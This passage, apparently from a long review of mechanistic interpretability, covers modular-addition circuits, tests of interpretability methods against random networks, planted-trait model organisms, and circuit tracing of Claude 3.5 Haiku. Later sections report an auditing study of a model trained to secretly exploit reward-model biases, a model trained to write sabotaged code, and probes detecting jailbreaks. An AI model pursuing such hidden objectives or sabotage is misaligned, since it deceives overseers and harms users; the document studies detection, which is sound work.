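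A pizza network uses the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. Modulo 7, the sums 1 + 1, 0 + 2, 3 + 6 and 4 + 5 all give 2, and their halfway points lie on one line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the halfway point. This requires only absolute values, which ordinary units can easily compute.

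The method is weak when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their halfway point is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet. The pizza score at each frequency is the clock score multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b) / p)|. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 for 1 + 1 but only 0.22 for 3 + 6, where the runners-up score 0.14. Adding k = 2 helps because 3 and 6 are next to each other on the k = 2 circle. The right answer then scores 1.12 and the runner-up 0.36.

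The researchers used this weakness to tell the methods apart, since only a pizza network's scores should depend on the difference between the two numbers. They calculated how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference, relative to how much it varies overall. The result was 0.17 for a typical pizza network and 0.85 for a typical clock network. They also cut the networks down to a few circles. With one circle, the pizza network was right 32.8% of the time and failed completely at certain differences. With three, it was right 91.4% of the time, while three were enough for the clock network to get everything right.

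Zhong's group then varied how much of the trained attention a network kept. Networks switched fairly abruptly from pizza to clock as this share increased, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Some networks seemed to combine the two methods. Both methods can give perfect answers, so a behavioural test of an intact network would not show which one it used. The explanation of the 2023 network does not hold for all closely related networks.

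The survey also found more variety than the two names cover. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34% arranged the numbers in clear circles, as did only 6–12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study. These figures probably overstate the variety in ordinary networks, because the sample included many with unusual attention and the test for a circle was strict.

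### From explanation to proof

Even the explanation of a one-layer network had a gap. Researchers knew what went into the 512 units and what came out, but they had confirmed the step in between only by trying every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained this step for pizza networks. Each unit responds most strongly to halfway points in one direction, and the directions cover the circle fairly evenly. A unit's contribution to an answer's score is like the area of a thin rectangle under a curve. For each frequency, the rectangles add up to approximately the area under the curve, which is proportional to the score the answer should get.

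Yip and colleagues also found that the clock formula explained 98% of the variation in a pizza network's final scores, compared with 86% for the pizza formula. Most units carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which raises the right answer's score just where the pizza method is weak. Zhong and colleagues had noticed these weaker waves but concluded that they hardly affected the final answers.

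The 2024 study tested its explanation by turning it into a proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which researchers write a program that takes the network's parameters and an explanation, and returns a level of performance the network is guaranteed to reach. A better explanation guarantees a higher level with less computation. Running the network on every possible input also gives a guarantee, but it requires no understanding of the network, and nobody could do it for a language model.

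*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross and others, applied the method to small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. Knowing more about the mechanism led to shorter proofs, and the strength of the guarantee measured how faithful an explanation was. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, gave proofs of this kind for networks trained on a family of operations that includes modular addition.

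For the pizza networks, sending all 3,481 pairs of numbers modulo 59 through the layer takes about 228 million multiplications in each direction. A proof whose length grows only with the number of parameters takes roughly 69,000 steps, ignoring constant factors, or about 3,300 times fewer. But the shorter proof guarantees only that the rectangles miss the true area by at most 48–70%, depending on the frequency, whereas trying every input shows that they miss it by 3–5%. The proof also covers only one step in the network, so it does not establish that the final answers are right.

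Gross and others identified one reason such guarantees are weak. An explanation leaves small errors that follow no pattern, and a proof has to assume the worst about them. Suppose 1,000 leftover terms can each add or subtract 0.01. If their signs are random, they usually come to about 0.3 in total, but a proof must allow for a total of 10. The problem gets worse as errors pass from one layer to the next.

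### One scheme or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are versions of the same algorithm. They compare what the networks do to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how remainders can together identify a number. For example, several whole numbers below 15 leave 2 when divided by 3, and several leave 4 when divided by 5, but only 14 does both.

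A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by, so the networks can only do something similar. At each frequency, a unit responds when the answer is in a group of numbers close together on that frequency's circle. The groups differ between frequencies, and the right answer is the number that best fits them all. McCracken and colleagues trained clock, pizza and simpler networks with one to four layers. In all of them, the first-layer units followed simple waves, and in most settings the researchers could replace units with fitted waves without losing accuracy.

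Their theory also explains why a handful of frequencies is enough. In a simplified model with randomly chosen frequencies, four frequencies modulo 113 give at least an even chance that the right answer beats every other answer by 0.4. Modulo 12,769, which is 113 squared, eight frequencies give the same chance of a lead of 0.8. The number required therefore grows with the logarithm of the modulus, p. When the researchers trained networks with many values of p, the number of frequencies also grew this way.

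Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the two kinds of attention lead to different algorithms. They grouped the units by frequency and compared the shapes these groups form in hundreds of circuits. The shapes were equivalent in both kinds of network. The two papers share several researchers, so they do not independently confirm each other.

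Whether the clock and pizza methods count as one algorithm or two depends on the purpose. The scheme they share is enough for someone looking for the method in an unfamiliar network, but you have to distinguish the two to explain which sums a damaged network gets wrong.

Later results suggest that the scheme is common. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) changed the learning rule and measured how much the networks' output scores depended on the difference between the two numbers. Every network measured at least 0.976 on the scale where Zhong's clock network had measured 0.85, so none used the pizza algorithm. One of the alternative rules produced a network that spread its computation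 over more frequencies.

### How well researchers understand the network

Anyone can predict the trained network's answers by doing the modular addition, so correct predictions are weak evidence that a person understands the network. The table applies the main senses of understanding to harder tasks.

| Sense of understanding | How far researchers have got |
|---|---|
| Predicting behaviour | They can say which sums a pizza network will get wrong when it has only one circle, but not when a network will grok |
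| Changing behaviour | They can disable the skill by removing ten directions, and can favour clock or pizza through the choice of attention |
| Knowing the parts | They can give a frequency for most units, but 79 of the 512 in the original network fit the simple formulas less well |
| A short description | Five frequencies and five weights account for 95% of the variation in the scores of a network with 227,000 parameters |
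| Deriving the network from its training | They can partly explain which frequencies it adopts, but not fully why it uses waves at all |
| A graspable account | Anyone who can read a clock can follow the main idea, though the role of the individual units is harder |

The weakest point is the derivation of this solution from the training process. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) shows how the random starting parameters decide which frequency each unit takes up in a simple two-layer network. But *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that earlier theories start by writing the parameters as waves, which assumes part of what they should explain. The fact that waves can solve the problem does not mean that training must find them. McCracken and colleagues also report that a network with one hidden layer and fixed inputs uses every available frequency, about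 half of p, while a network that has another layer or can learn how to represent its inputs uses only a few. They do not know why.

Researchers still know far more about this network than anyone knows about a whole language model. They have a mechanism, several kinds of causal evidence and a description people can use. Later corrections refined the explanation without overturning its main idea. This supports the claim that researchers can discover real algorithms by experimenting on trained models.

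### Why language models are harder

This success was unusually easy to achieve with modular addition because the researchers knew the right answer to every question, and mathematicians had long known that waves suit problems that go round in a circle. A researcher who saw a few sharp frequencies could therefore guess what they were for. Nobody has a comparable formula for summarising a report or giving medical advice, so a researcher could see the mechanism behind either task without recognising it.

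The task also has a compact solution, because five frequencies are enough to compute all 12,769 sums. A language model, by contrast, has to store separate facts, such as those about balloons, that no short rule covers.

Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual work on a network with a single circuit, whereas larger models use many circuits for harder tasks. They are unsure whether the approach will scale, or whether all the behaviour of large models has an explanation that people could understand. Automated tools may reduce the work, but errors would still build up in long proofs.

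Grokking may also be less common in language models than its fame suggests. It depends on showing a network the same limited data many times. When the researchers used at least 60% of the possible sums for training, the network generalised at once. A small transformer that they trained to add five-digit numbers grokked if it saw only 700 examples, but not if it got new ones at every step. Developers train language models mostly on text that the models have not seen before, so a long delay between memorising and generalising is less likely. Sudden gains can still happen without that delay. For example, the five-digit network learned different digits of the answer in separate jumps.

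The research method seems the part of this work most likely to carry over to larger models. Researchers can find a mechanism in a small model, derive a measurement from it and then look for the same pattern in a larger one, as they did with induction heads. Nanda and colleagues consider this more realistic than a complete account of a large model. It would explain only parts of the model, and researchers could not check those explanations by trying every input.

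## Whether the methods can tell a true explanation from a false one

The case for empirical study assumes that experiments can find a model's real regularities even when nobody can check every input. One way to test this assumption is to try the methods on a system people already understand and see whether the results are correct.

### Lesions in a games console

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard tools of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Engineers had already photographed the chip's circuits and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate the whole chip and record every transistor while it started Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

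Jonas and Kording imitated a neuroscientist's lesions by disabling one transistor at a time, fixing it in the "on" state. They then started each game and noted whether its first picture appeared.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

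The chip's transistors form general-purpose parts, such as adders, that any game can use. But a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors, because 186 transistors each stopped only one game when damaged. Suppose that Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that subtracts before it draws its first picture. Damage to the subtraction circuit would then stop only Donkey Kong of the three, but it would also stop a fourth game that subtracts early.

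The experiment was nearly perfect, since each lesion changed exactly one thing and anyone could repeat it with the same result. The mistake is to conclude that a transistor is for a particular game because the game needs it. Researchers who ablate part of a trained model can make the same mistake. If removing a component spoils only the model's arithmetic, the component might do arithmetic, or it might do something more general that the other tasks in the test didn't require.

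Other tools gave similarly mixed results. Jonas and Kording found five transistors whose activity closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though none of them directly controls brightness. A statistical method for inferring influence between parts of the chip correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. Those signals are real, but someone who knew only them would have little idea how the chip computes.

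Jonas and Kording suggest that it would have helped to make the chip repeat a single operation, so that a lesion affected only one kind of computation. They also suggest looking for particular parts, such as the adders that processors are known to contain. Interpretability researchers can do both. OpenAI's researchers wrote narrow tasks such as closing a quotation, and Nanda's group recognised the waves in its network because mathematicians already used waves for such problems. The processor experiment is therefore better evidence against collecting data without a hypothesis than against experiments in general.

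Testing a method against known answers also has a disadvantage. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, warns that researchers may credit the method with an answer they supplied themselves. She prefers to test the tools on trained networks whose algorithms nobody knows. Researchers would use a tool to form an explanation, use the explanation to predict the result of a new experiment, and then run the experiment. The idea of a Donkey Kong transistor would probably fail this test if researchers tried more games.

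### A worm with a known wiring diagram

Biologists have been in a similar position with the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. John White, Sydney Brenner and others published its wiring diagram in 1986, but nobody has yet derived a full account of the worm's behaviour from it. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strong most connections are or whether they excite or inhibit the next cell. Neurons that aren't directly connected also affect each other through chemicals that spread between them.

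Researchers who have a trained model's parameters don't face these gaps, because they know the strength and sign of every connection. The worm is therefore weaker evidence about trained models than the processor is. Jonas and Kording knew the processor's wiring and how every part behaved, and their tools still gave no adequate explanation of how it worked.

Lesions have also worked in the worm. In 1985 Martin Chalfie and others killed individual cells with a laser and worked out which neurons the worm uses to move away from a light touch. They had a single well-defined behaviour to explain, which Jonas and Kording wished they had too.

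### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Computer scientists can test a method in a way biologists can't, by replacing a network's weights with random numbers, which erases everything the network learned. If the method shows what a network has learned, it should give a clearly different result for the random version.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this test on methods that mark the parts of a picture that mattered most to a network's decision. They randomised the weights of several image networks layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the maps before and after. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed even when every layer was random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training. Maps from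 two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, did change, so those methods passed.

A second test used networks trained on pictures with shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of those labels. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the strokes of a handwritten digit, so the map looked sensible even though the network had learned nothing useful about digits.

Some methods multiply each input by the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when that input changes slightly. For the unit that averages two numbers, the gradients are its weights, 0.5 and 0.5. If one pixel is black (0) and the other bright (8), the products are 0 and 4. With random weights of 0.3 and −0.7, they are 0 and −5.6. The second product has changed sign, but a map that shows only the size of each product marks the bright pixel both times. Adebayo and colleagues saw this effect in a photograph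 of a bird. After they randomised much of the network, people could still recognise the bird in such maps, although the signs no longer matched the originals.

The test can also underrate a method. When a photograph contains only one object, a correct map marks much the same pixels as an outline of the object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both marked the object that determined the answer, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network. A method that fails the original test gives poor evidence on ordinary photographs, but it may still work on other tasks.

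### Features in random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar test on sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on the activations of Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of copies with random weights. They then picked 100 features at random from each autoencoder. A language model read passages that activated a feature and described the feature. It then used the description to judge whether other passages had the right words marked.

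In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave every word new random numbers each time it appeared, and scores fell to about the level of guessing. This suggests that random networks score well because they still respond to a word such as "March" in much the same way each time. A feature can then pick out that word and be correctly described as "the word March", but this description doesn't show what the network learned.

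Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random networks when they calculated the entropy of the words that activate each feature. A feature that responds to one word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as it should if the features there represent more abstract things. In random models, most features stayed tied to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore allow that autoencoders may find something real in trained models, but conclude that a good average score for descriptions is not enough to show it.

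The random models scored lower at smaller sizes, and earlier researchers had found a clear difference between trained and random transformers with a single layer. The score is therefore worst at distinguishing trained models from random ones when the models are larger, which is where researchers most need it.

### Known features and random directions

Researchers can also check autoencoders against features they planted themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations, each a list of 100 numbers that combined about 20 of 3,200 known features. Some features were much more common than others, as in real models. Four kinds of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

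When all the features were equally common, the fourth kind of autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. One of the others recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, although it still reproduced about two thirds of the variation in the activations. An autoencoder can evidently reproduce activations fairly well without finding the features that make them up.

Korznikov and colleagues then studied a real language model, Gemma 2 2B. Each feature in an autoencoder has a direction, the pattern it adds to the activations when it is active. Training normally sets these directions, but the researchers kept each one close to a random starting point.

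| Test | Fully trained | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of a language model using the features' descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of one feature at recognising a concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the editing test, for example, a researcher changes the features for "Paris" so that the model places the city in Japan but still says people there speak French. Because the procedure learns which of tens of thousands of features to swap, it may find a combination that works even if the features are poor.

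The table makes the autoencoders look worse than they are, because "near random" is a loose limit. Each direction can turn by up to 37 degrees, so training can still improve it considerably. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the share of variation reproduced fell to 0.58 and success at editing fell to about 0.6. So these two tests do detect learning, but they can't show that an autoencoder has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues present the work as a criticism of the tests and suggest that developers of new autoencoders should show a clear advantage over the random versions.

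Two autoencoders trained on the same model can also find different features. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from the language model Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. With about 131,000 features in each, only about 30% of the features appeared in both. If autoencoders reliably found a model's own units, far more should match. However, the model may have many more features than one autoencoder can hold, and each run may find a different sample of them. Researchers can partly guard against this problem by training several autoencoders and relying mainly on the features that recur, though this could also discard real but rare ones.

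### Several explanations that all fit

Even a method that never gives a positive result on random networks could leave several explanations possible. Statisticians call a question non-identifiable if different answers fit all the evidence a method can collect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates this with a model with one input, either 0 or 1. Parts A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The table compares the possible circuits with the model.

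| | Output matches in normal use | Output for input 0 when someone sets A to 1 | Output for input 0 when someone sets B to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | yes | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | yes | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with neither | no | 0 | 0 |

Three of the four circuits reproduce the model's normal behaviour perfectly. Choosing the smallest doesn't identify the correct one, because A and B tie for smallest. Setting each part to 1 in turn does identify it, because only the circuit with both parts then gives the right outputs. The interventions to try are obvious in this example, but in a large network with many backups, some of which may work only in certain contexts, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

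Maxime Méloux and others showed in 2025 that several explanations often fit a trained network equally well, at least when the network is small. They trained networks on simple logical functions, such as detecting whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, and kept the networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Several different circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and more than one algorithm could match the network's internal states. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, many incompatible circuits remained even when the researchers accepted only the smallest faithful ones.

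The swapping tests of causal abstraction, which check whether a model computes by a proposed algorithm, are stricter because they intervene on activations. But their result depends on how freely a researcher may translate between activations and the algorithm's intermediate results. Suppose a network stores two numbers separately, then adds them and a third in one step, but a researcher wrongly believes that it adds the first two beforehand. Swapping either stored number gives 9 or 11 instead of the 14 expected if the researcher were right, so the test rejects this belief.

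Now let the researcher describe the two stored numbers by their sum and difference:

1. For the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the sum of the first two is 3 and the difference is −1.
2. For the inputs 4, 7 and 6, the sum of the first two is 11.
3. The researcher returns to the first run, replaces the sum with 11 and keeps the difference of −1. The two numbers that fit are 5 and 6.
4. The network adds 5, 6 and 3 and answers 14, as the researcher predicted.

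The wrong belief passes the test because the translation did the addition that the researcher attributed to the network. In 2025, Denis Sutter and others proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can match any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. They also got a perfect match between randomly initialised language models and an algorithm for a language task that the models could not do.

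Researchers can reduce this problem by allowing only simple translations, such as straight directions in the activations, but they can't remove it, because the sum-and-difference translation is also simple. The restriction works if models store information in this way, but researchers who assume they do may miss anything a model stores differently.

When several explanations remain, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them, so that readers don't mistake one for the only answer.

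### The salmon and the random baseline

The paper's title refers to a 2009 study by Craig Bennett and others. They put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis at the time reported activity related to the task in parts of the salmon's brain.

The cause was a simple failure to account for the number of statistical tests. Software divides a brain scan into thousands of small volumes and tests each one. With 8,000 volumes and a threshold that lets through one false alarm in a thousand, about eight will seem active by chance. Neuroscientists can prevent this by using a stricter threshold when they run more tests.

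Interpretability researchers need that correction too, but it doesn't solve their other problems. A classifier trained on a random network's activations can do much better than guessing, because the activations still contain information about the input. The result is real, so no stricter threshold will remove it, but it isn't evidence that the network computed anything useful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes comparing a trained network with many random ones:

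p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

A small p means that a random network would rarely do so well. If none of 100 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If seven match it, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The paper applied this comparison to three simple classifiers.

| What the classifier had to find in the activations | Compared with guessing | Compared with 100 random networks |
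|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive (BERT) | all layers clearly better | no layer reliably better |
| A word's part of speech (BERT) | better | only the middle layers reliably better |
| The latitude and longitude of a named place (Pythia) | much better | the final layers reliably better |

The third result supports earlier reports that language models contain a map of the world, but it also shows that much of the map is already present in the model's first step, which turns each word into numbers. The random networks in this test kept that step from the trained model. Those numbers alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers lowered the figure to about 38%, while passing them through the trained layers raised it slightly.

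A result that fails the comparison is harder to interpret, because BERT may well represent whether a review is positive in a way that this classifier, with 1,000 sentences, couldn't distinguish from what random networks preserve. Researchers can randomise the whole network to test whether training made any difference, or randomise one layer to test what that layer contributed. These checks take little compute because many methods don't require researchers to retrain the model. Researchers can use them to rule out many false discoveries, but not to choose between two explanations that both outperform the random networks.

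### Predictions made in advance

Researchers can also deceive themselves through choices they make after seeing the data. In a 2020 study, 70 teams analysed the same set of brain scans to test the same hypotheses, and they often reached different conclusions. A researcher who studies a trained model has at least as many choices to make, including which prompts to use, which layer to examine, how to remove a part and how to measure success.

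Many researchers in medicine and psychology now preregister their studies by publishing the hypothesis and planned analysis before collecting data. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared 55 large heart disease trials. Of the 30 published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Other things also changed over that period, but the drop is large enough to suggest that many of the earlier successes came from researchers being free to choose which outcomes to report.

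Some interpretability researchers have made good predictions without formally registering them. OpenAI's researchers, for example, foresaw a model's mistakes on long nested lists. Barez and colleagues cite several recent calls for claims that others can reproduce and could prove false. A prediction is most useful when rival explanations imply different results. A circuit with only part A, one with only part B and one with both all correctly predict the small model's normal behaviour, so a registered prediction about that behaviour would not help researchers choose between them.

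Preregistration suits the later stages of research better than the early ones, because researchers can't register a hypothesis about a kind of unit they haven't noticed yet. They can explore one model freely and then register a prediction about another.

### Models with planted traits

Testing a method on random networks shows how often it finds something that isn't there. To learn how often it misses a real trait, researchers need a model with a known trait, which they can create by training. They call the result a model organism, the name biologists use for widely studied species such as *C. elegans*.

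In 2025 Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send prompts to the model, failed. This is a more realistic test than asking whether a feature's description sounds right, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from interpretability rather than from reading the training data.

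The way researchers plant a trait in a model can distort the test. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reviewed 11 earlier projects. All had measured how often the model showed the intended trait, but none had fully measured whether it could still hold an ordinary conversation.

Wang and colleagues then re-examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden rules, such as a rule for when to buy a car. That training had taught the models to give the right answer, often as a bare yes or no. It had also lowered their average score for general conversation to 86% of the original model's and made their written reasoning easy to tell apart from the original's. Wang and colleagues retrained the models on pairs of better and worse answers, which restored much of what the models had lost.

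This changed how well one of nine interpretability tools performed: the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into the words the model would predict if it stopped at that point. The lens's ability to reveal the hidden rule improved most in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Changes in the models' abilities and naturalness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the lens's improvement. A researcher who had tested the lens only on the damaged models would probably have underestimated it.

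Wang and colleagues found the same tendency in 19 models with harmless quirks. The tool's success correlated with general knowledge at 0.76 and with natural reasoning at 0.58. With so few models, the true correlation with natural reasoning could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

Crude training can also make a tool look better than it is. Training a model on many documents about one topic, such as baking cakes, can leave traces of that topic in the model's activations even when it processes unrelated text. A tool can then find the trait instilled this way far more easily than it would find one that developed during ordinary training.

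Wang and colleagues recommend checking a model organism's knowledge, conversation, reasoning and activations as well as its planted trait. They also suggest mixing its parameters with those of the original model:

new parameter = (1 − q) × original parameter + q × parameter after training

Mixing an original value of 0.20 with a trained value of 0.30 at q = 0.7 gives 0.27. A smaller q keeps the model closer to the original but weakens the trait. The researchers tried this on medical models with planted biases, such as a bias towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. The mixed models kept more of their abilities. As before, an AI agent looking for the biases tended to do better on less damaged models.

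Even a carefully made model organism has a trait that somebody chose and planted. A tool that finds nine out of ten planted traits may find far fewer of those that arise by accident, and nobody has a complete list of accidental traits to check it against. Researchers could partly test this by giving the tools' users a model with a known accidental fault, such as GPT-4's trouble counting 29 letters, without telling them what to look for.

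## Whether partial understanding brings prediction and control

An explanation can be true and still not be worth the effort of finding it. The third premise of the case for empirical study is that knowing a model's regularities justifies that effort. The best evidence on this is what people have done with partial explanations of real language models, such as predicting a model's behaviour in new situations or changing one behaviour without making others worse.

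### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at particular answers. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model correctly answered "Austin". It might have got there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

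1. The researchers trained a substitute for the model's ordinary units. It had 30 million features, only a few of them active at once. They kept the model's own attention patterns and added a correction for whatever the substitute got wrong on this prompt.
2. They calculated how strongly each active feature affected later features and the answer, dropped the weak connections and grouped related features by hand. The resulting diagram ran from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin.
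3. Because the diagram described the substitute, they tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that favour naming a capital, it gave answers that were not capitals.
4. They ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. When they put these in place of the Texas features in the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

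The swap is the most convincing step because damage to the model could produce a wrong answer but would be very unlikely to produce this one. The model also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so it apparently used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even these show only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When they studied rhyming poems written by the model, they found features for a planned rhyme word in about half the cases. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the substitute model may have lacked the features needed to represent the plan.

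A trained researcher can usually see the overall picture of a successful case in one to two hours. If the failures take as long, each success takes four to eight hours of work, not counting follow-up experiments. Barez and colleagues report that training a substitute for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours of processor time, although researchers can then use it on any number of prompts.

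### A model with a secret

In the auditing game that Samuel Marks and others ran in 2025, every team except the one that could only send prompts found the model's hidden objective. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, which automatically rate answers during training, by exploiting biases they supposedly had. One supposed bias was scoring recipes higher when they included chocolate.

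Lindsey and colleagues traced how this model came to answer "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup. Features for the judges' biases favoured this answer only weakly. Features for ordinary cooking topics, such as herbs, favoured it more strongly, so training had apparently also built in a direct tendency to recommend chocolate. Still, suppressing the bias features was enough to change the answer to "vegetables".

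The researchers were surprised to find the bias features active in every conversation with a user, whatever the subject. They suggest that auditors could look for features permanently tied to the assistant's role. Auditors would not have to guess the objective first, which would be a real advantage over testing outputs. But the researchers who traced the chocolate answer already knew the objective, so their work does not show how often internal evidence alone would expose an unknown one.

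Lindsey and colleagues think their method, used this way, is very likely to miss the computation that matters for safety. They say that finding nothing wrong should only slightly reduce suspicion of a model.

### Words the model has not written

In July 2026 Gurnee and others at Anthropic published a simpler way to read activations, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens links patterns in the activations to words that the model could produce, now or later. It needs no substitute with millions of features, only one table of numbers for each layer:

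entry in the table = average of (change in a final activation / small change in an activation at this layer)

Multiplying a layer's activations by its table and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words. The researchers averaged over many positions in 1,000 texts, which separates a general link with a word from a coincidence in one text. Suppose that strengthening one pattern raises the score of "spider" by 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 in three texts. The average is about 0.47, so the lens links the pattern with the word. If another pattern raises the score by 1.2 in one text and lowers it by 0.6 in each of the other two, the average is 0 and the lens shows no link.

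Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes experiments on what these patterns do. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8, and "spider" appears in the lens although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers to separate questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency.

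The patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed the most active ones throughout a text, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero. In another test, they replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Claude processed a Spanish passage. When questioned, Claude said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage, it did so in Spanish. Editing these patterns can therefore control some uses of a piece of knowledge but not others.

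The researchers also used the lens to design a new kind of training. They predicted that if a model reasons with patterns for things it might write later, then changing what it would write when interrupted should also change how it behaves when it is not interrupted. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in uninterrupted conversations, which the training had not covered, and removing the newly learned patterns undid most of the improvement. This is among the best evidence for premise 3, because an incomplete explanation led to a correct prediction about training that people would otherwise have had little reason to make.

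The evidence that the lens can expose bad intentions is weaker. One model, trained to write subtly sabotaged code, had patterns for "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" even as it began to answer ordinary coding requests, while an unmodified model did not. However, "fake" also appeared in the lens when another model read emails that testers had invented. An auditor who saw only that word could not tell whether the model was planning a deception or had noticed one. The lens also covers only concepts that fit into a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

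### Where simpler methods did better

In March 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's safeguards. Their simplest detector was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags the request if the total passes a threshold. The competing detectors used an autoencoder's features instead of the raw activations.

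The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of request missing from its training examples. A detector with a single feature did badly even on familiar requests. With about 20 features, it did well on familiar requests but clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Probes trained on activations reconstructed by the autoencoder also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded some needed information. The team decided to give autoencoders a lower priority, though it had found them useful for spotting faults in data.

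This result shows that people can use a model's internal information without knowing its features or circuits. It doesn't support studying only outputs, because a probe reads activations. But a probe needs labelled examples of the thing it should detect, so somebody has to suspect the problem first. For example, nobody would have thought to train a probe for a secret interest in chocolate. Lindsey and colleagues defend their own method by arguing that simple tools can test a guess about a model, but that making the right guess is often harder.

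Barez and colleagues report several other practical comparisons, and the results are mixed.

| Aim | Method | Result |
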